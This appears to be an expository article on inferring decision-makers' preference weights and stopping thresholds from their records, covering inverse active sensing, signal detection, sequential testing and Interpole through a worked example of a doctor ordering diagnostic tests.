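# Inferring preference weights and decision thresholds from observed decisions

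## The problem of reading preferences from decisions

A doctor who suspects a dangerous infection orders a test, reads the result, perhaps orders another, and eventually stops testing and names a diagnosis. Inferring preferences from decisions means working backwards from a record of such cases to how much the doctor fears missing the infection, how much she minds the price of another test, and how sure she has to be before she names a diagnosis. Statisticians, economists, psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have all worked on versions of this problem, often under different names.

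A doctor's record lists tests, results and diagnoses, including for patients who deteriorated before she made a diagnosis. Suppose she orders four tests where her colleagues order two. She may dread a wrong diagnosis, regard tests as cheap, distrust the laboratory, or follow a departmental rule that she has never thought about. These explanations would lead to different behavior if conditions changed. If the hospital doubled the price of a test, a doctor who dreads errors would probably keep ordering, while one who thought tests were cheap would cut back.

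Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, ask whether doctors really care more about correctly diagnosing a lethal disease than about another condition with similar symptoms, and by how much. Active sensing is the task of choosing which tests to run, when to stop and what final answer to give. Inverse active sensing recovers the preferences behind those choices. The motive is partly practical, since some groups of patients may receive less thorough diagnostic work than others, and financial incentives can skew which tests doctors prescribe. Estimating the priorities implicit in the records might expose either problem.

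A doctor's answers can differ from the doctor's actions, so asking, though simpler, may not reveal the preferences behind the decisions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from language models playing economic games. The researchers fitted a preference model to each language model's elicited responses alone, then compared the predictions with what the language model did in the last round of each game, when it had no later move to plan for. In every game, every language model earned more for itself than its elicited responses had implied.

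### The agent and the analyst

The doctor is the agent, and she does not know whether the patient has the infection. The analyst is an outsider who reads the record later and does not know what the doctor cares about. *Observing the Observer (I)* (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010) describes the same arrangement in neuroscience, in which a subject draws inferences about the world and an experimenter draws inferences about the subject's inferences. The doctor's inferences and the analyst's are easy to confuse because both can use Bayes' rule and its vocabulary. Here "belief" always means the doctor's probabilities about the patient, and "posterior" means the analyst's probabilities about the doctor.

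Suppose the doctor starts with a prior of 20%, the share of patients with these symptoms who have the infection. The test comes back positive for 80% of infected patients and 20% of the others. These percentages are likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence under each possible answer. She then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the products to sum to one. After a positive result, the products are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for infection and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for no infection, so her belief in infection rises from 20% to 50%. If the results are independent given the patient's true condition, a second positive result raises it to 80% and a third to 94%.

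If she regularly names the infection after two positive results and never after one, her decision threshold, the belief at which she stops and commits, is above 50% and no higher than 80%. We cannot narrow that range from the record as long as her belief moves in jumps that large.

Few doctors do this arithmetic, and Jarrett and van der Schaar say that real decision-makers most likely do not perform exact Bayesian inference. Their model uses the belief only to summarize the information the doctor had received by each point. The analyst can compute that summary from the record, given the accuracy of the tests and how common the disease is.

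### How the analyst learns from a choice

The analyst now uses Bayes' rule to infer the doctor's preference weights, which are numbers that represent how heavily she counts errors, missed deadlines and the cost of tests. For each candidate set of weights, the analyst needs a likelihood, which is the probability that the doctor would make the observed decision if she had those weights. Calculating it requires a forward model, which predicts behaviour from given weights.

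The simplest forward model has the doctor always take her best option. It is also a fragile one. A single slip in a thousand cases would have probability zero under her true weights, and the analyst would have to discard them. Most forward models therefore allow for noise, and the usual choice is softmax, in which worse options remain possible but become rarer the worse they are:

probability of an option = exp(−ρ × its expected loss) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all options

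The inverse temperature ρ sets how strongly the doctor favours the option with the lower expected loss. Suppose that at a belief of 50% a cautious doctor faces an expected loss of 2 if she orders another test and 3 if she names the infection straight away. With ρ = 0 she chooses each option half the time. With ρ = 1 she orders the test about 73% of the time, and with ρ = 3 about 95% of the time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this the Boltzmann model of "noisily-rational choice", and economists call it the logit model.

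Suppose there is a second candidate, a hasty doctor with the two losses swapped, so that with ρ = 1 she orders the test only 27% of the time. The analyst starts with even odds between the candidates and sees the doctor order a test at a belief of 50%. The posterior probability that she is the cautious one becomes 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.27), or 73%. If she also orders the test for two more patients at that belief, it rises to 95%.

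An analyst who had assumed ρ = 3 would have reached 95% after the first patient. How quickly the analyst becomes confident therefore depends on an assumption about the doctor's noise, which is a good reason to estimate ρ along with the weights, as Jarrett and van der Schaar do. These two candidates were also chosen to give different predictions. Other candidates may predict the same record equally well, and no number of patients like these would then distinguish them.

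### Bounded rationality

An agent is boundedly rational, in the sense used here, when her decisions fall short of the best plan for her own preferences. The doctor can fall short in several ways. She may have limited foresight and compare stopping now with doing one more test, without considering that two cheap tests together would settle the diagnosis. She may follow a simple rule, such as a score sheet on which two positives mean treatment regardless of the patient's history. She may make random errors in carrying out her plans, such as forgetting an order or ticking the wrong box. She may also have mistaken beliefs.

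Softmax describes forgotten orders and wrong boxes fairly well, but not mistaken beliefs. Suppose the doctor thinks that half of such patients have the infection, when only 20% do. One positive result raises her belief to 80%, and she stops there, one test earlier than a colleague with the same threshold and the correct prior. An analyst who assumes she started from 20% will calculate that she stopped at a belief of 50%, and will conclude that her threshold is much lower than it is. Because her error is in the same direction every time, data on more patients will only make the analyst more confident in the wrong threshold.

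In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman warn more generally that people depart from optimal choice systematically, and that treating these departures as random error can lead to mistaken conclusions about what people want. Their method infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. Besides false beliefs and poor planning, they consider inconsistency over time, where someone discounts the future so steeply in the short run that she abandons an earlier plan.

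### From the detection criterion to inverse decision-making

Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, cite signal detection theory, which psychologists had developed by the 1960s, as an early case of such inference. In that theory, an observer receives a noisy reading and must say whether a signal is present. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average readings with and without a signal, measured in standard deviations of the readings. Her criterion is the reading above which she answers yes. In *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, which models monkeys' choices, a larger reward for one answer moves the criterion but not the two distributions of readings.

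The criterion already supports a small inference about preferences. Suppose the doctor has a single blood marker with d′ = 2 and 20% of her patients have the infection. By the formula in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, she would be right most often with a criterion ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.69 standard deviations above the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose she instead says "infection" for any reading above the midpoint. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* places the best criterion where the two curves cross once each has been scaled by its frequency and its reward. The unscaled curves are equally high at the midpoint, so either she values catching an infection four times as much as clearing a healthy patient, or she believes that half her patients are infected. As Straub and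 colleagues put it, the criterion takes in both prior beliefs and a cost function, and we can't tell from its value alone how much is due to each.

Economists came to the problem by studying consumers, and they call the preferences they infer from people's choices "revealed preferences". In the 1970s, Daniel McFadden's logit model let them estimate these preferences from choices that are partly random. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals behind a sequence of actions. Chris Baker and colleagues described a Bayesian version, called inverse planning, in 2009.

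Medical statisticians developed a separate approach. *Inverse Decision Theory* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2006) starts from a given decision rule in cervical cancer screening and characterises the losses that would make it optimal. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) later showed that inverse decision theory is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning in which the agent cannot see the true state of the world. Its running example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. She makes one yes-or-no decision on the information she has, so the example doesn't cover when to stop testing. *Observing the Observer (II)* (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010), the companion paper to the neuroscientists' work, does cover timing and uses reaction times to study how a subject decides when to decide.

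Psychologists call inferring preferences from decisions "inverse decision-making". In 2011, Jern, Lucas and Kemp's *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* used the term for the hypothesis that ordinary people guess what someone likes from what they chose by running a model of decision-making backwards. Straub and colleagues use it for a statistical method that researchers apply to their subjects, and list "cognitive tomography", "doubly-Bayesian analysis" and "inverse optimal control" among the method's other names.

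### Do people reason this way themselves?

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) reports the experiments in full. The participants did the analyst's job of inferring preferences from choices. Each of 85 students received 47 cards, each showing a choice somebody had made among one to five bags of candy. The chosen bag always contained a target candy, X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. About half of them did the task with electric shocks instead of candies, and judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

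Someone who takes a single X over a bag of four other candies must like X a good deal, but someone who takes a bag of four candies including X over a bag with one may just want more candy. The model reproduces this intuition. It adds up the values of the candies in each bag, uses softmax to turn the totals into choice probabilities, and applies Bayes' rule. In a small worked case, each candy is worth either 1 or 2, with a 40% prior probability of 2, and the person chooses among three bags that hold one candy each: A, B or X. If the person picks X, the probability that X is worth 2 rises to 56%. If every bag had contained X, the probability would have stayed at 40%.

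For candies, the model's ordering and the students' average ordering had a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order throughout. Jern and colleagues fitted no parameters to get that figure. They also tested parts of Bayes' rule separately. Ranking the choices only by how likely each would be if X were the person's favourite gave a correlation of −0.51, because this ignores how likely the choice was anyway. A person offered only one bag, for example, will take it whatever her preferences. Ranking only by how surprising each choice was gave 0.74.

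The rival account was that people rely on surface features, such as how many candies the chosen bag held or how many bags the chooser turned down. A regression on ten such features, tested on held-out choices, averaged 0.77 for candies, and a version with a penalty against overfitting reached 0.85.

The shock results are less decisive. The inverse model's correlation was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on whether it ranked choices by the estimated value of X or by the probability that X was the most tolerable shock. But the penalised regression averaged 0.88 on unseen choices, and for 21 of the 39 students in the analysis a single feature was enough to match the inverse model. The 2011 paper had already found that students in this condition used different strategies. Eight fitted one version of the inverse model, 12 fitted the other, 9 fitted feature-based models better, and 10 belonged to no group.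 The case for inverse decision-making as a description of how people think is therefore strong for desirable things and mixed for unpleasant ones. Because the choosers on the cards were hypothetical, the study can measure how people interpret choices but not how often they are right.

A further experiment tested whether people expect others to choose perfectly. Thirty participants compared pairs of choosers, such as one who had picked X once and one who had picked it several times. They judged the repeated choice to be stronger evidence of a liking for X, although repetition would add no information if choosers always took the best option. In all eight comparisons, their judgements matched the softmax model rather than the model of a perfect maximiser. Jern and colleagues doubt that the softmax model applies to every decision, because few people given a choice between $10 and $20 would choose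 probabilistically, and few observers would expect them to.

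## How an optimal agent's preferences set its decision thresholds

The usual starting point for a forward model is to assume that the doctor plans perfectly. She knows how common each disease is, how accurate the tests are and how likely the patient is to deteriorate while she waits, and she always follows the plan with the lowest expected loss. Her decision thresholds then follow from her weights, unlike those of a doctor who takes them from a rulebook.

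### The loss function

Jarrett and van der Schaar score an episode by adding up losses for inaccuracy, lateness and the cost of tests:

loss = η_a(θ) × [θ̂ ≠ θ and τ < δ] + η_b(θ) × [τ = δ] + Σ η_c(λ) × c(λ)

Here θ is the true answer and θ̂ is the answer the doctor names. The deadline falls at step δ, and the episode ends at step τ, when she decides or the deadline arrives, whichever comes first. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so she is penalized by the accuracy weight η_a(θ) for a wrong answer given in time and by the deadline weight η_b(θ) for giving no answer in time. The last term sums over every test λ she orders, multiplying the test's price c(λ) by η_c(λ), how much she minds paying it.

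The accuracy and deadline weights depend on which answer is true, so η_a(infection) is the loss from missing an infection. If a doctor's η_a(infection) is 0.75 and each test adds 0.03 to her loss (a weight times the test's price), then running two tests and missing an infection gives her a total loss of 0.75 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.81.

The deadline is a random event, such as a complication that ends the diagnostic process. Its probability at each step depends on both the test and the true disease, because an invasive test can cause a complication sooner and some diseases progress faster than others. Earlier models of the problem had either no deadline or one that the agent's choice of test could not affect.

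### The final choice

The easiest part of the problem is which answer a doctor should give once she has stopped testing. Let the first answer be "no infection" and the second "infection", and let p be the probability she assigns to "no infection". In one of their simulations, Jarrett and van der Schaar use accuracy weights of 0.25 for the first answer and 0.75 for the second.

If p is her belief that the patient is healthy, her expected loss is 0.75 × (1 − p) from saying "no infection" and 0.25 × p from saying "infection". The two are equal at p = 0.75. She therefore says "no infection" only when p exceeds 0.75, and says "infection" whenever she believes the chance of infection is above 25%. With more than two possible answers, she multiplies her belief in each by its accuracy weight and chooses the answer with the largest product.

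This determines which answer she gives if she stops. Whether she should stop also depends on how her belief might change if she carried on.

### When survival is evidence

In the previous section's arithmetic, only test results moved the doctor's belief. Once the risk of deterioration depends on the disease, the fact that the patient is still stable is informative too. Write r(θ, λ) for the probability that the deadline strikes during test λ when θ is the true answer. If it does not strike and the test gives result ω, then

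new belief in θ ∝ (1 − r(θ, λ)) × probability of ω given θ × old belief in θ

and she rescales the products as before.

Suppose her belief in infection is 20%, and that during the test an infected patient has a 20% chance of deteriorating and an uninfected patient a 2% chance. A positive result alone would raise her belief to 50%. But the patient has also stayed stable, which is slightly more likely without the infection. Multiplying her initial belief by the chances of a positive result and of staying stable gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 for infection and 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.157 for no infection, so her belief rises only to 45%. If the patient had deteriorated, there would have been no test result, and the deterioration would have raised her belief to 71%, too late to be useful.

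Jarrett and van der Schaar separate the two sources of information exactly. If the patient stays stable, the belief in infection falls from 20% to 17% on average over the possible test results. In general, while the episode lasts, the belief in an answer falls on average if that answer carries more than the average risk, and rises if it carries less. If every answer carries the same risk, the survival factors cancel and the belief updates in the ordinary way.

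The calculation assumes that test results are independent given the true disease. Jarrett and van der Schaar acknowledge that this does not hold for every kind of test. For instance, a second reading of the same contaminated sample would give the doctor much less information than the formula implies.

### Why the agent stops

At any belief, the doctor can either name an answer or order a test and find herself at a new belief with the same choice to make. Dynamic programming solves such problems by assigning to each belief the lowest expected loss from there onwards. That number has to satisfy Bellman's equation:

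lowest loss at a belief = the smaller of (a) the expected loss of the best answer now, and (b) for the best test, its cost plus the average lowest loss at the beliefs it may lead to

The agent stops when (a) is no larger than (b). In *Notes on Normative Solutions to the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off in Perceptual Decision-Making*, Drugowitsch (2015) plots both quantities against belief and finds the thresholds where the two curves cross.

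In the infection example, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, the test is right 80% of the time, each test costs 0.03 and, for simplicity, there is no deadline. At a belief of 50%, naming the infection has an expected loss of 0.125. Testing once more and then deciding is slightly worse, at 0.03 plus an average loss of 0.10. But a negative result would return her to 20%, where another test is well worth its cost. Including that option brings the expected loss of testing at 50% down to about 0.101, so she orders the test. At 80%, no plan improves on stopping. The same is true at 6%, the belief she would reach after one negative result from her starting belief of 20%. She therefore names the infection after two positive results, not after one.

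If the hospital doubles the cost of a test to 0.06, testing is no longer worthwhile when the probability of infection is 50%, even with the option of a further test. She still tests at 20%, but now diagnoses the infection after a single positive result. Her threshold for diagnosis has fallen from between 50% and 80% to between 20% and 50%, although she minds a missed infection as much as before.

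Bellman's equation defines the lowest losses in terms of each other, which doesn't by itself guarantee exactly one solution. A standard way to solve it is to start with arbitrary guesses, put them into the right-hand side, and repeat until they settle. This works easily when the number of steps is fixed or the agent discounts the future. Neither is true here, but Jarrett and van der Schaar prove that the deadline also makes the guesses converge. If every test carries at least a 2% risk of ending the episode, each repetition shrinks the largest error in the guesses by at least 2%, so they settle on the equation's only solution.

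### The shape of the stopping regions

Each answer has its own set of beliefs at which the doctor stops testing and gives that answer. The set always includes certainty that the answer is correct, because a doctor who is certain would pay for a test and learn nothing. It is also convex, meaning it contains every belief on the straight line between any two of its members.

To see why, suppose that naming the infection is optimal at 80% and at 90%, and that the doctor's belief is 85%. Imagine a tip that would move her belief to 80% or 90%, with equal probability. She would name the infection either way, so her expected loss with the tip would be the average of the losses at 80% and 90%. That average equals the loss from naming the infection at 85%, because the loss from a given answer is linear in her belief. She can't do better without the tip than with it, so running a test at 85% can't beat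 naming the infection.

With two answers, the stopping regions lie at the two ends of the line of possible beliefs, and their inner edges are the decision thresholds. If the doctor wants a test at any belief at all, she wants one at the break-even point between the answers, because otherwise the two regions would meet there and cover the whole line. This happens when tests are expensive enough, and she then decides without testing.

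With three answers, the possible beliefs form a triangle whose corners each represent certainty in one answer, and each stopping region is the area around a corner. Jarrett and van der Schaar computed such a case, with accuracy and deadline weights that rose from the first answer to the third. The optimal agent needed the least certainty to choose the third answer, because missing it carried the largest penalty, and needed more to choose the first. A single doctor can therefore require different levels of certainty for different answers on the same day.

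### Choosing the next test

When several tests are available, the doctor wants one that teaches her a lot before the deadline without bringing the deadline closer. Jarrett and van der Schaar call the two considerations surprise and suspense. Written out in full, their result is that the best test has the highest value of

I − (1 − S) × B − cost of the test

The surprise, I, is her lowest expected loss now minus her lowest expected loss after the test, with the latter counting only the cases in which the patient is still stable. S is the probability that the deadline does not pass during the test, weighting each possible disease by how much she would mind missing the deadline for it. B is the deadline weight she expects at her current belief, so (1 − S) × B is the expected loss from the deadline passing during this test.

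Suppose she puts the probability of infection at 50% and has time for one more test. A blood test is right 80% of the time and carries a 1% risk of a complication, while a biopsy is right 95% of the time and carries a 10% risk. Neither risk depends on whether the patient is infected, and the two tests have the same price. With a deadline weight of 1, the expected loss is 0.109 for the blood test and 0.123 for the biopsy, so she chooses the blood test. With a deadline weight of 0.8, the losses are 0.107 and 0.103, so she chooses the biopsy. Her choice switches at a weight of 0.85. An analyst can therefore learn something from her choice of test about how much she minds a missed deadline, even in episodes where she meets it.

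The name "surprise" is slightly misleading, because even a useless test can score on I. If the test carries a 10% risk of deterioration, it scores a tenth of her current expected loss, since a patient who has deteriorated needs no further tests and cannot receive a wrong diagnosis. The deadline term accounts for the penalty for deterioration, so both terms are needed to determine whether a test is worth running.

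Cost weights also affect the order and number of tests. In another computed example, four diseases fall into two groups. One test distinguishes the groups, and each group has a further test to distinguish its diseases. The optimal agent identifies the group first, then the disease. When Jarrett and van der Schaar lowered the cost weights, the agent began to double-check results before committing to a group.

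### Two answers and a steady stream of evidence

In the 1940s, statisticians solved a simpler version of the stopping problem, with two possible answers, one kind of observation and no deadline. Abraham Wald and George Barnard independently developed the sequential probability ratio test. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes its wartime origins. After each observation, the user multiplies a running total by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one answer divided by its probability under the other. She stops when the total crosses either of two fixed bounds. For our doctor, each positive result multiplies the total by 4 and each negative result divides it by 4.

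*Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no procedure with error rates as low as this test's needs fewer observations on average, whichever answer is true. The proof minimises a weighted sum of errors and time, much like the loss function above. So for a problem of this kind, the agent's weights determine only where the bounds go, not the form of the best strategy.

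An exact formula for the bounds is easier to get without the jumps. If each observation is weaker but observations come more often, the doctor's belief moves more smoothly, and in the limit it follows the drift-diffusion model. Psychologists use this model for tasks such as judging which way a cloud of flickering dots is moving. The model is easiest to write in log-odds, ln(belief ÷ (1 − belief)), which are 0 at a belief of 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. The log-odds start at 0 if the priors are equal, then drift towards the true answer at an average rate k, the information rate, while noise pushes them up and down. The agent decides when they first reach +L or −L.

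Nguyen, Josić and Kilpatrick (2018), in *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model*, give the two results we need. In the present notation they are:

error probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^L)

mean time = (L ÷ k) × tanh(L ÷ 2)

Under the first formula, the agent is wrong exactly as often as her belief at stopping implies, so if she stops when she is 90% sure, she is wrong 10% of the time. The second formula follows from the first. When she stops, the log-odds have moved on average L × (1 − 2 × error probability) in the direction of the truth, which equals L × tanh(L ÷ 2). Dividing this by the rate of drift gives the average time taken.

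### From threshold to weight

Let w be the penalty for an error, the same for both answers, and c the cost of a unit of time. The agent chooses L to minimise

w ÷ (1 + e^L) + c × (L ÷ k) × tanh(L ÷ 2)

A small increase in L lowers the error probability at a rate of 1 ÷ (2(1 + cosh L)) and lengthens the mean time at a rate of (L + sinh L) ÷ (k(1 + cosh L)), where cosh L and sinh L are half the sum and half the difference of e^L and e^−L. At the best threshold the penalty saved equals the cost of the extra time. Setting w times the first rate equal to c times the second gives

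wk ÷ c = 2(L + sinh L)

The psychologist Ward Edwards derived the condition in *Optimal strategies for seeking information* (1965), which extended the statisticians' criterion to how people choose their thresholds. Bogacz and colleagues restate the condition in the notation of the drift-diffusion model. Its right-hand side rises steadily with L, so each threshold corresponds to exactly one value of wk ÷ c, and an analyst who knows an optimal agent's threshold can infer that value.

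| Belief at stopping | L | Mean time, in units of 1/k | Implied wk/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.76 | 13.3 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 24.8 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.50 | 108.2 |

Suppose evidence arrives at a rate of k = 1 per hour and an hour of the doctor's time costs $100. If she stops at 95% confidence, she is treating an error as a loss of about $2,480, compared with about $10,820 if she stops at 99%.

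Four percentage points of belief make that much difference because each further reduction in errors takes more time as the agent nears certainty. Raising the threshold from 90% to 91% prevents one error in every hundred cases and adds 0.14 ÷ k to the mean time. Raising it from 98% to 99% also prevents one error in a hundred, but adds 0.77 ÷ k, more than five times as much. Only an agent with a very large error penalty would accept that delay. The term 2 sinh L equals the odds at stopping minus their reciprocal, so near certainty wk ÷ c roughly tracks the odds, which are 19 to 1 at 95% and 99 to 1 at 99%.

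The weights of the most careful agents are the hardest to estimate precisely. Mistaking a threshold of 90% for 91% changes the implied value only from 13.3 to 14.6, but mistaking 98% for 99% changes it from 56.8 to 108.2.

The optimal threshold also depends on the information rate. Drugowitsch computed optimal thresholds for tasks of varying difficulty and found that the belief at stopping falls as the evidence gets weaker, because waiting yields less information. By the formula, a doctor who stops at 95% would stop at about 89% if evidence came in half as fast. A low threshold may therefore reflect a poor test rather than a careless doctor, so the analyst must estimate k before drawing any conclusion about w.

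### When the formula needs changing

Even when deliberation takes no money or effort, it delays the next case for an agent with a queue of similar ones. Drugowitsch shows that if she wants as many correct answers per hour as possible, she should add the average reward she earns per hour to any direct hourly cost, and use the total as c in the same formula. For example, an agent who gains one point per correct answer, learns at k = 1 per minute and has a fixed gap of about 21 minutes between cases earns at most 0.04 points a minute. Her optimal threshold is 95%, even though the only penalty she attaches to an error is the point she fails to earn.

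A constant threshold also results from the assumptions. In Jarrett and van der Schaar's model, the risks and accuracies of the tests do not change during an episode, so the doctor's best action depends on her current belief and not on how long she has been testing. If she does not know how informative the evidence in a particular case will be, her best action also depends on time. A long stretch without a clear answer suggests that the case is hard, and Drugowitsch finds that the optimal stopping belief generally moves towards 50% as time passes.

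Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2022), in *Normative decision rules in changing environments*, used dynamic programming to study rewards that change partway through a decision, at a time the agent knows in advance. When the reward starts very low and is due to rise, the best policy is to wait for the rise, no matter how sure the agent is. When it starts very high and is due to fall, the threshold drops to 50% just before the fall, so the agent answers with whatever evidence she has. For starting rewards between these extremes, the optimal threshold can rise and fall within a single decision, even though the reward changes only once.

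## Agents whose thresholds are not derived from their preferences

An optimal doctor's thresholds follow from her weights, so an analyst who knows how the tests and the disease behave needs to estimate only the weights. If the doctor instead follows a rule, such as treating after two positive results, her weights no longer determine when she stops testing, and the analyst has to estimate her threshold as a separate parameter.

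An agent with a fixed rule may look the same as an optimal one until conditions change. In the earlier example, doubling the cost of a test made the optimal doctor diagnose after one positive result instead of two. A doctor who always waits for two positives would have had the same records before the increase, but would still wait for two after it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses the link between costs and thresholds to check whether an agent acts optimally. An analyst observes one agent running sequential tests in several environments. Because the best strategy always has thresholds, the analyst only needs to compare the expected costs of threshold policies.

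A rule-follower's cutoff is not derived from her preferences, but the analyst still has to assume something about how she decides. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) points out that behaviour alone reveals nothing useful to an analyst who assumes nothing about how the agent decides. In its framework, the analyst fixes some parameters and estimates the rest, and the agent can be either an optimal planner or a rule-follower. The analyst fixes the planning method and estimates the weights for the optimal doctor, but fixes the form of the rule and estimates the cutoff for the rule-follower.

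### The greedy look-ahead agent

A greedy look-ahead agent plans only one step ahead. She scores each test as if she would have to give an answer straight after it:

score of test λ = η_c(λ) × c(λ) + g(η_d) + expected loss if she has to decide one step later

The first term is the weighted cost of the test. In the second, η_d is a list of threshold parameters, one for each answer, and g is a function that turns them into a number. Jarrett and van der Schaar, who give this definition, do not specify the form of g. The third term averages the loss from her best answer over the results she might see. If the deadline arrives during the test, the deadline weight replaces the loss from an error. She runs the test with the lowest score, unless answering now has a lower expected loss.

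In the earlier example, at a belief of 50%, the expected loss is 0.125 for naming the infection and 0.13 for testing once more before deciding. Without a threshold term, the greedy doctor therefore names the infection at this belief, while the optimal doctor would test.

If g(η_d) is −0.01, the greedy doctor's score falls to 0.12 and she tests too. Starting from 20%, she makes the same choices as the optimal doctor at every belief either of them reaches. But if the cost of a test rose from 0.03 to 0.04, the greedy doctor would stop at 50% and the optimal doctor would still test.

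The threshold term in the published formula is the same at every belief, so lowering it makes the agent slower to give any answer. The formula would need a term that varies with the agent's belief to describe someone who, for reasons unrelated to the penalties, wants to be surer before saying "no infection" than before saying "infection".

Jarrett and van der Schaar list the optimal agent's parameters as η_a, η_b and η_c, and the greedy agent's as η_b, η_c and η_d. The greedy agent has thresholds where the optimal agent has accuracy weights, and neither has both. (The third term of the greedy score still needs some penalty for a wrong answer, so the analyst has to fix one beforehand, say 1 for every answer.)

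This limits what "joint recovery" of preferences and thresholds can mean in their paper. The analyst searches across kinds of agent and estimates the parameters for each. She could conclude that the doctor is optimal and minds a missed infection three times as much as a false alarm, or that the doctor is greedy and has certain thresholds, but not that the doctor minds a missed infection three times as much and stops at 80% out of habit. A model with both kinds of parameter is easy to write down, but whether the analyst could separate them using a record of decisions depends on how much the conditions in the record vary.

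### Information seekers and scoring rules

An information-maximising agent, or infomax agent, chooses the tests that she expects to leave her least uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability she gives each possible answer. With two possible answers, entropy is 1 bit when she gives each a probability of 50% and 0 when she is certain.

Entropy is a poor guide to when to stop testing. At a belief of 80%, the doctor in the example would name the infection whatever one more test showed, so that test alone is worthless to her. It would still lower her expected entropy from 0.72 bits to 0.54. An agent who cared only about entropy would keep testing as long as any test was informative.

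*Active Sensing as Bayes-Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Ahmad and Yu, 2014) raises this problem for models of eye movements. Infomax has no principled stopping rule, and neither does an earlier greedy model, which directs gaze to wherever one more glance would most improve the chance of finding the target. The modeller has to add a fixed threshold to both.

Ahmad and Yu simulated a search for a target among three locations, with a penalty of 1 for an error and 0.1 for each time step. They set the infomax agent's threshold so that its accuracy roughly matched the optimal agent's. This favoured the infomax agent, because the infomax model gave no way of finding that threshold. When there was no penalty for moving the gaze, the two agents performed about equally well. When each move carried a penalty of 0.2, the infomax agent moved its gaze noticeably more often than the optimal agent,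 because its objective did not include that penalty. Raising the penalty for time also made the optimal agent stop at lower confidence, whereas a fixed threshold does not change with the penalty.

Jarrett and van der Schaar mention a further case, the scoring schemes common in medicine and hiring. Their cutoff is in points, which need not correspond to any fixed belief. Suppose a score sheet for an infection adds a point for each positive result, subtracts one for each negative result and calls for treatment at two points. In a clinic where 20% of patients have the infection, two points correspond to an 80% belief that the patient is infected. In a clinic where 5% have it, they correspond to 46%. A doctor who took her score sheet from the first clinic to the second would appear to need much less certainty before treating.

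### Interpole

Interpole, the method introduced in *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues, 2021), describes an agent by how she updates her beliefs and what she tends to do at each belief. It gives her no preferences or weights and does not assume that she plans.

Her updating follows the form of Bayes' rule, but with her own numbers in it. After action a and result z,

new belief in state s′ ∝ P(z given a and s′) × Σ over s of [P(s′ given s and a) × old belief in s]

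The sum allows for changes in the patient's condition between visits. All the probabilities, including the agent's initial belief, are the agent's own and may be wrong, so the analyst estimates them rather than looking them up.

For her choices, each action has a point in the space of beliefs, and

probability of an action ∝ exp(−ρ × squared distance from her belief to the action's point)

The doctor is most likely to take the action whose point is nearest her belief, and the decision boundary between two actions is where their points are equally far away. In one simulation, the point for further monitoring is at a 0.5 probability of disease and the point for declaring the patient diseased is at 1.3, since a point may lie outside the range of possible beliefs. The boundary is halfway between, at 0.9. With ρ = 10, the doctor declares disease about 4% of the time at a belief of 0.8, half the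 time at 0.9 and 83% of the time at 0.95.

Describing choices by points rather than rewards also makes the estimation easier, because Hüyük and colleagues can calculate directly how a small change in any parameter affects the fit. With rewards, each step of the search would require solving a planning problem at least as hard as finding the optimal strategy.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) divides behaviour in a similar way. In its task, an agent samples from four cues to find the one biased towards red. The model describes how each agent departs from an ideal Bayesian observer, both in how it accumulates evidence and in how it turns the resulting beliefs into choices.

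### Simulated doctors with mistaken beliefs

Hüyük and colleagues first simulated a doctor who monitors a patient and eventually declares the patient diseased or healthy. Each test result is wrong 40% of the time, and the doctor initially considers disease and health equally likely. In one version, the doctor knows the error rates. In another, she believes the test misses only 20% of diseased patients instead of 40%.

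The mistaken doctor tends to declare a patient healthy after two negative readings. She believes each one multiplies the odds of health by 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, so two raise her estimated probability of health from 50% to 90%. With the true error rate, each would multiply the odds by only 1.5, and two would raise the probability to 69%. An analyst who estimates the true error rate and assumes the doctor knows it will therefore put her threshold at about 70%, as one rival method did. Interpole correctly put it at about 90%.

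These two explanations fit the two-negative episodes equally well, but they differ on mixed results. After one positive and one negative reading, the mistaken doctor is 60% sure that the patient is healthy, whereas a doctor with the true error rates would be back at 50%.

These are the results for the mistaken doctor from 1,000 simulated episodes. Mismatches are in thousandths, and a mismatch of 0 means the estimated probabilities are exactly right.

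| Method | Mismatch in beliefs | Mismatch in choice probabilities | Error in stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpole | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.14 |
| Recurrent neural network | none estimated | 191.8 | 2.22 |
| Imitation, test accuracy estimated first | 83.2 | 125.4 | 3.80 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, test accuracy estimated first | 83.2 | 144.0 | 3.46 |
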